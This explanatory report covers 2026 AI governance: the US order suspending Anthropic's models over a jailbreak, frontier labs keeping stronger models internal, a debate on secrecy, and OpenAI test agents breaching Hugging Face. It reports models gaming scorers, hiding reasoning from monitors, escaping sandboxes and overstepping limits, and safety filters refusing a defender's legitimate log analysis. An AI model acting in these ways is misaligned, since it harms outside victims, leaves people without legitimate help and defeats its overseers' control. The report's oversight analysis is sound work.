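- 12 June, 1 p.m. Washington time: Officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models, citing a "national security threat" without details, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026).
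- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: The Commerce Department's letter arrived, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.
- 26 June: The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: It lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something. The restriction covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, wherever they were. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Export law applies to people inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

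Under the order, Americans could have kept using Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests also reach Anthropic through other companies' software. If a bank in Ohio builds Fable 5 into its programming tools, Anthropic sees the bank's account but does not know whether the engineer using them is American or an Indian citizen on a work visa. The only sure way to comply that evening was to turn the models off.

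In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the rule by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). But he did not say which military uses the models made possible, or why a rule aimed at a few countries should also cut off a hospital in Canada. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials wanted a safety intervention and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This explanation of the mismatch is plausible, but officials have not confirmed it.

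Lawyers also disagreed about whether export controls applied. Users receive Fable 5's answers over the internet, but not its weights or code, so *Harvard Law Review* doubted that the law counts this access as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

### The case for the order and the case against

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined.

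If that account is right, there is a good argument for acting fast, because Fable 5 was on sale worldwide and withdrawing it later would not take back an exploit that an attacker had already obtained. There is also an argument for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak would let anyone try it, which is an example of Bostrom's data hazard. This justifies hiding the technique, but the government could still have published its standard for deciding that a jailbreak was serious enough to act on, and briefed Congress privately. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent by four members of the House and published by Rep. Liccardo's office, offered to hold a classified meeting.

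Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would have been far more serious because it unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argued that every model on the market is open to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

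Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about marginal risk. On 30 June it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who had seen the findings thought they involved ordinary defensive questions. If all this is accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere, and it took Mythos 5 away from the people repairing software.

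But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and it had a product to defend. It did not mention the exploit code in its 12 June statement and acknowledged it only on 30 June. It had also admitted in its launch post that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. An official who knew this could reasonably have worried that a narrow jailbreak would soon become a wider one. The public evidence supports Anthropic's side of the technical argument, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

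### What nobody outside can check

Unpublished evidence about who had access to Mythos 5 could reverse that judgement. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had gained access to the model. If so, an adversary had the full model, and the quality of Fable 5's safeguards was irrelevant. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

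The two sides also give different accounts of how much notice Anthropic received. Sacks says Amodei refused a request to fix or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw them and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The request Sacks describes may have been the 90-minute demand. The House members asked when officials first raised their concern, whether Anthropic had a chance to address it, and whether the government had tested other models against the same standard.

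Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the researchers' opinion of the safeguards does not explain the order. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had gone out without the review by other departments that an export licence normally gets.

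Because the government published no reasons, people looked for other motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sources told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that personality differences had contributed to a hasty decision. None of this shows that the danger was invented, but the government gave outsiders no way to check whether it was right about the jailbreak. The professional association ISACA concluded in *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* that it was "almost impossible to know from the outside" who was right.

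### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department rather than Anthropic now held the list, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

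He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these terms from a letter Reuters had seen. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

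Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which affected ordinary programmers. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic believed that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work, so by its own account it had made the product less useful for very little safety. The classifier may still have been a sensible concession to get the models back.

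Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, computing power for testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily others can find them. If such a scale had been available in June, officials could have announced a score and the threshold for action while keeping the technique secret.

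### GPT-5.6 and the next order

The same informal system also affected OpenAI that month. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch, as Sobhan reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed in July.

The executive order provides for officials and developers to identify such "trusted partners" together, and calls the arrangement voluntary. Developers had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models in an afternoon, so they had good reason to agree. Kessler himself told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The government may well choose early users more fairly than a company would, but a customer left off the list has no published criteria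 to meet and no obvious place to appeal.

Customers have begun to plan for another shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that depends on a frontier model, identify which foreign employees use it, and prepare for controls on other models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. Companies can also protect themselves by running an open-weight model on their own servers, which the government cannot turn off by sending its developer a letter. If the government published its criteria for restricting models, customers could judge which ones were at risk. Without those criteria, a cautious company has to prepare to lose any American model, including those that no official intends to restrict.

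## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had models stronger than any they sold. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, lets the company's staff benefit first by having the model write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Customers knew the same evening when Washington cut off Fable 5, but they and regulators may not know that a model kept inside a company exists. Defenders of internal deployment say it keeps dangerous technology away from thieves and rivals. Critics say it leaves very few people to judge whether the technology is safe.

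### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported on the unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people who knew of discussions inside the two companies. According to the summary in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in internal tests. Employees thought some of them might never be released to the public.

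Yeni Şafak reports that the sources had two main worries. The first was about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for particular results. A model rewarded whenever its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test, and the sources said advanced systems could learn to get round guardrails in the same way. They also said that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Developers try to catch bad behaviour by reading the notes a model writes while it works on a problem, but some internal systems had reportedly given misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes one researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

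The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to stop training more advanced ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions another option, which is to give customers only some of a model's abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A chemist, for example, could use a tool built on the model but couldn't ask the model for anything else. Selling such applications would bring in some revenue and limit misuse by customers, but it would do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

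OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither company announced a general halt. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first and no longer understood how serious the risks were. Axios's report included no response from executives to the charge about profit.

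Inc. Russia points out that nobody outside the companies can assess how large the described threats are, because the companies keep the models' characteristics secret. The summaries of the Axios report give no failure rates, so when sources say that control was difficult or at times impossible, they could be describing one odd experiment or most of a long series. Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones do.

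Outsiders can check one of the claims about capability. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a long-unsolved problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, said they had verified it. Anyone can repeat that check without access to the model. No such check exists for the claim that a model deceives its monitors, and a correct proof does not show how the model behaves on other tasks.

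The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a week before the Axios report, provides indirect evidence about how stronger models behave. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These findings about a model on sale make the employees' account of stronger models more believable, though they cannot confirm it.

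The card also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open whether another model had already reached that level inside the company.

### What OpenAI had already disclosed

Six days before the Axios report, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on how it controls models during research, internal deployment and public release. The post described an incident on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A research model in training had exploited a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

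The company rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without a live internet connection, behind several layers of isolation. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it had concluded that a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, was not enough by itself. It also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. Someone must first notice the problem and give the command, which may take much longer.

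Once a model moves from training to internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can connect it to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged that this raises the risk and said it relies more at this stage on alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), system-level protections and real-time monitoring. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right about concealed reasoning, that monitoring is becoming less reliable.

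The new requirements centre on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had written that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November it was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepting that this would slow its releases.

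So far the delays have been short. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The dates of the pause are unclear. On 23 October, 33 days after the incident, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. Either training had restarted well before the announcement, or the 11 days cover only part of what OpenAI stopped. A regulator would want to know which, because nobody has a chance to object if a company restarts in private.

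### The case for secrecy

The most concrete reason to keep a model closed is the risk of theft, because anyone who steals the weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay predicting that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. He thought the leading laboratories protected their work so poorly that they were in effect handing it to the Chinese government.

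Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard both their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a rival who steals it needs only a tenth as many chips to match the inventor. In 2024 he considered these secrets the more urgent problem, because researchers were then working out the methods that would lead to much stronger systems. He expected weights to become decisive later, once models could do AI research, because a thief could then run thousands of copies to develop the next model.

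The research organisation RAND examined how hard it would be to stop such thefts. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should withstand:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
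| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND thought the fifth level was not yet possible and that companies would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. It also advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and to let fewer people handle them. These are good reasons to keep weights and algorithmic secrets inside the company, but not test results or incident reports, since a company could reach the fifth level and still publish both.

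Advocates of secrecy also argue that publishing results spurs competitors. A rival that learns a method works knows where to put its money, even if the details stay hidden. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and concealed most of the model's working. DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model four months later. DeepSeek may already have been well on its way, so the example doesn't prove that the announcement helped. But it suggests that once a company has shown that something is possible, hiding the details won't protect its lead for long. To hide the milestone itself, the company would have to keep the model off the market.

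Closed laboratories also say that a lead gives them time for safety work. A company eight months ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months testing and repairing a model and still release first. If someone steals the weights, the rival catches up immediately, and the leader has to choose between cutting the tests short and falling behind. Better security therefore helps a company that intends to be careful keep the time it needs for testing.

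This works only if the leader spends the time on safety. The evidence from autumn 2026 is modest. OpenAI stopped for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that the delay was a way to strengthen security, but it also said that it had decided independently of any safety incidents.

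Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to know how long it can safely pause. In the proposal for common limits that InfoCom describes, OpenAI complained that it had accepted the competitive disadvantage of pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that cannot see its rivals' progress has to assume that they are close behind and careless. If every laboratory hides its progress, each will pause for less time than it safely could.

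Some advocates of tight security oppose secret projects for a different reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should keep powerful weights and chips away from terrorists, much as they control fissile material. But it warns against a secret national programme to build superintelligence, because a rival state would probably detect the enormous data centres and sabotage them rather than let its enemy become dominant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter every side from racing ahead, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. It depends on each government knowing fairly accurately what the others are building, since a government that guesses wrong may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

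### Kokotajlo's argument against training in secret

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published through his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is the fullest argument against secrecy. Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race more dangerous. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030, and that by default its existence will be a closely guarded secret for some months.

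He starts from a guess that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced to the public. GPT-4 fits this guess, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it the following March. The gap may have changed since. In November 2026 the public learned about the Riemann proof while the model behind it was still unreleased, so a company may announce an ability long before it sells the model. The announcement matters more to a regulator than the release, because it is the first chance to ask questions.

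Kokotajlo then predicts that leaders will prolong the secrecy as the stakes rise, because they will fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, they will use the system to automate their research. The record so far is mixed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, but OpenAI has since published its internal measurements of progress and an account of a serious failure in its training. Kokotajlo also expects automation to reduce the number of people who have to know about a secret project. Automation had not done so by November, when more than two dozen people were able to brief Axios.

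Kokotajlo's central premise is that only a few dozen people would work on whether the latest system can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to heed. No public count of these people exists, so the number is a forecast. They would face unsettled questions, such as whether a model should obey the company or the government if the two conflict, and whether to accept a slower and weaker design because people can monitor its thoughts. His prediction of government involvement has partly come true, since the executive order of June 2026 asks developers to show officials their models before release. But he imagined officials who would help a company keep its secret, while the administration's dispute with Anthropic took place largely in public.

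He concludes from this that the most likely result is a superhuman system that has the wrong goals but that its makers believe is safe. The general mechanism is plausible, because a small group working in a hurry will miss things that a larger one would catch, and its members have reasons to believe that they have not taken huge risks. His probabilities are much less convincing. The percentages he gives for various kinds of failure "if I was forced to guess" add up to only 95, and two of the numbered types do not appear in his list of definitions.

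Even if the system is safe, the same small group would control something more capable than everyone else's experts. The group could use that power against political opponents or to escape blame for its own earlier recklessness. There is no direct evidence for this premise, because nobody has shown that this kind of AI exists. Jeremy Howard has already complained about a milder version of the problem, saying that Anthropic reserved for its own researchers the help that Fable 5 denied to others.

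Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness because he came to believe the race is happening anyway. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, an announcement cannot speed them up. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the information from the American public.

The claim about speed is the weaker of the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in autumn 2026, so at least some developers could speed up if a rival's announcement frightened them. The claim about spying is a reasonable guess, since hobbyists got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But it applies mainly to governments with large intelligence services. A criminal group or a small laboratory may learn of a new capability only when somebody publishes it.

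### The Manhattan Project

Both sides compare frontier AI with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over AI development in a similar way and wanted comparable security. Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson, writing that the project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The history mostly supports his claim, though it needs some corrections.

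Officials concealed the Manhattan Project's early spending inside larger military budgets. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into war contracts, began asking about one of the project's plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. By 1944 the project needed so much money that Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. Nearly everyone else in Congress voted for the funds without knowing what they were for. Truman learned the details in April 1945, after he became president.

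Kokotajlo says the project was kept secret partly for fear that Congress would cut its funding, but he gives no source. In 1944, however, officials briefed congressional leaders on the project to keep the funding.

Soviet intelligence learned much more about the atomic bomb project than most of Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, one of several people at Los Alamos who passed on information, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. He also recounts how the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote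 to Stalin.

An advocate of security can accept all of this and still conclude that AI laboratories need better protection than Los Alamos had. Theft of a model's weights is even more dangerous than the comparison suggests, because the thief needs only enough computers to run them. Fuchs's information was of little use to the Soviet Union until it had spent years finding enough uranium and building the plants to process it.

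In another respect, the comparison with Los Alamos understates the danger of secrecy. Unlike a bomb, an AI model can act on its own while it is still being built. OpenAI's research model got onto the internet in the middle of its training. The people inside an AI company therefore have to control the technology while they are still making it, and as Anthropic has remarked, an internal model is not automatically safe.

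Kokotajlo also recalls that some of the project's physicists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that a small group correctly calculated that it would not. The group could rely on well-tested physics, and any competent outsider could have repeated the calculation. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a model will acquire in training. Additional reviewers are more useful when calculation can't settle a question, so the case for outside scrutiny is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb.

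Without the government's help, a company would find it hard to keep an AGI as secret as the United States kept the atomic bomb. In 1944 hardly anyone knew that the country was building the bomb, whereas everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic are building more powerful AI. The companies can still hide how far they have got and how badly the tests have gone, but they depend on customers, investors and employees who can resign and talk.

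### What companies could reveal

Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish the weights. Under his compromise the public would know what the latest systems can do, scientists could study them and criticise the safety case, and terrorists would still have no copy. He suggests three commitments for companies that reach an agreed level of capability:

- They would publish their best internal scores on every capability that matters.
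- They would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model still in use inside the company, under heavy monitoring.
- They would publish a safety case, keep it up to date, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission.

He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for dangerous behaviour. The same few executives would still make the decisions, but informed critics would be watching. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but argues that company leaders exaggerate this drawback, because a safety argument does little to help a rival train a better model.

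The safety case is the easiest of these to justify publishing, since a company can leave out technical details that would help a thief. Scores are more useful to rivals and harder to trust. The measurements of progress that OpenAI published in November come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

The main difficulty is giving access to ten thousand researchers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and unauthorised people got access to it through an outside supplier. With ten thousand users, somebody would almost certainly share a password or use the model to attack a computer system. The company could switch on its safeguards for outside users, but then researchers couldn't study how the model behaves without them. Giving a smaller group deeper access would avoid most of this problem.

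Other proposals call for giving different information to different people. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed in 2024 that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, and share the most important facts with selected outsiders such as government agencies. A government can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, but it can also keep them from voters, and Kokotajlo fears that kind of partnership between companies and government. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Some researchers would go much further and publish nearly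 all frontier research.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) see some of its unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This would directly test what the employees told Axios.

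Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team has six people and four months. They will have access to far more than Kokotajlo's ten thousand would have through a monitored connection, including the training records and the researchers who can explain them. But six people can follow only a few lines of inquiry in four months, and most of the world's specialists will have to wait for the team's reports.

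## The Hugging Face breach: what was disclosed, when and by whom

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. This was four months before OpenAI signed its agreements with those assessors. Nobody had told the agents to do it. Hugging Face warned the public before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Over the next two months, journalists and the Australian government revealed other incidents that OpenAI had not announced.

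### From the first notice to OpenAI's announcement

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had found no tampering with public models. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It also said that a swarm of AI agents had run the whole attack, but that it did not know which model powered them.

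Users could act on this notice without knowing who the attacker was. To name the model, Hugging Face would have had to delay the notice until OpenAI came forward.

OpenAI had some of the relevant information before the breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that in late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face.

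Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the breach. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

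OpenAI publicly disclosed its link to the breach on 21 July, a day after discovering it. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had learned only that week who was responsible.

OpenAI later corrected its first announcement on the same page. The announcement had described the stronger of the two models involved as "pre-release" (OpenAI, 2026), which sounded like a product about to go on sale. On 28 July OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Publishing after one day made some errors likely, but Hugging Face and other possible victims needed to know quickly.

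Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, published a separate investigation. Most of the dates above come from OpenAI's report, including the date of the missed warning in May. The company also admitted that it already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The admission is embarrassing but useful, because other developers can check whether they have the same gap.

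Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI also left out the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat, and it included no code, although Hugging Face had included some in July.

The outside investigation filled part of this gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that each agent had instructions to solve its cybersecurity task in one specified way, with a warning that any other way would fail. OpenAI had therefore not told the agents to use any means available. They also found that about 1,200 agents had shared the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

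The explanation of the attack also changed. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and had mainly been looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer that believed the July version might have concluded that hiding the answers better would prevent a repeat.

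OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board and conversations with nine of its researchers. It also provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse this material. The investigators took no fee. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

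OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the agreed terms excluded the incidents in training since May, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, the adequacy of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of these matters.

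The investigators also had little time. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They substantially revised their report after each return visit, and would have published a noticeably different account if they had stopped after two days.

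The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since these often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, read most of the material. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk said the model was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators caught several of its errors but could not rule out that it had misled them.

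Critics objected to the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry held after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the laboratory's goodwill for future access. The published findings are unflattering enough to suggest that the three investigators did not hold back. Krueger's point applies better to the questions OpenAI kept out of the agreement, such as whether its fixes will work.

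The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and study their training data. The November agreements partly provide for this. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

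### Why Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze, so it used AI models to reconstruct the sequence of the agents' actions, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

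As with the restricted features of Astra, a defender's request can look just like an attacker's. A hospital security officer may paste malicious commands into a chatbot and ask what they would do to a server, and so may a criminal who has bought the same commands. The request doesn't show that the officer is responsible for the server, so even a better filter will make mistakes unless the provider also knows something about the person asking.

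The agents attacking Hugging Face faced no such filter. Hugging Face guessed in its notice that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI had switched off the filters to measure its models' full abilities. The filters hindered only the victim in this case, although they may well have stopped other people from attempting attacks without anyone hearing about it.

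Supporters of open weights can fairly cite the episode, since Hugging Face needed a capable model that no provider could block. It also kept the attack data, including the credentials, on its own systems. But the attackers did not use an open-weight model, so the breach does not show how often criminals would use one or how much it would help them.

Reading an attack log is easier than carrying out the attack, so a model may be good at reading logs but far from able to attack. The episode therefore supports letting defenders keep a competent model on their own machines, but it does not show that developers should release weights as capable as those of the models that broke in. In August OpenAI predicted that open models would soon reach comparable capabilities. If they do, a model that a defender downloads to read logs could also help someone else attack.

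Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to choose and test a model of their own before they need one. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to do this at short notice. A commenter on the notice asked whether a company with much less hardware could do the same, which is a reasonable worry for a school or a small clinic.

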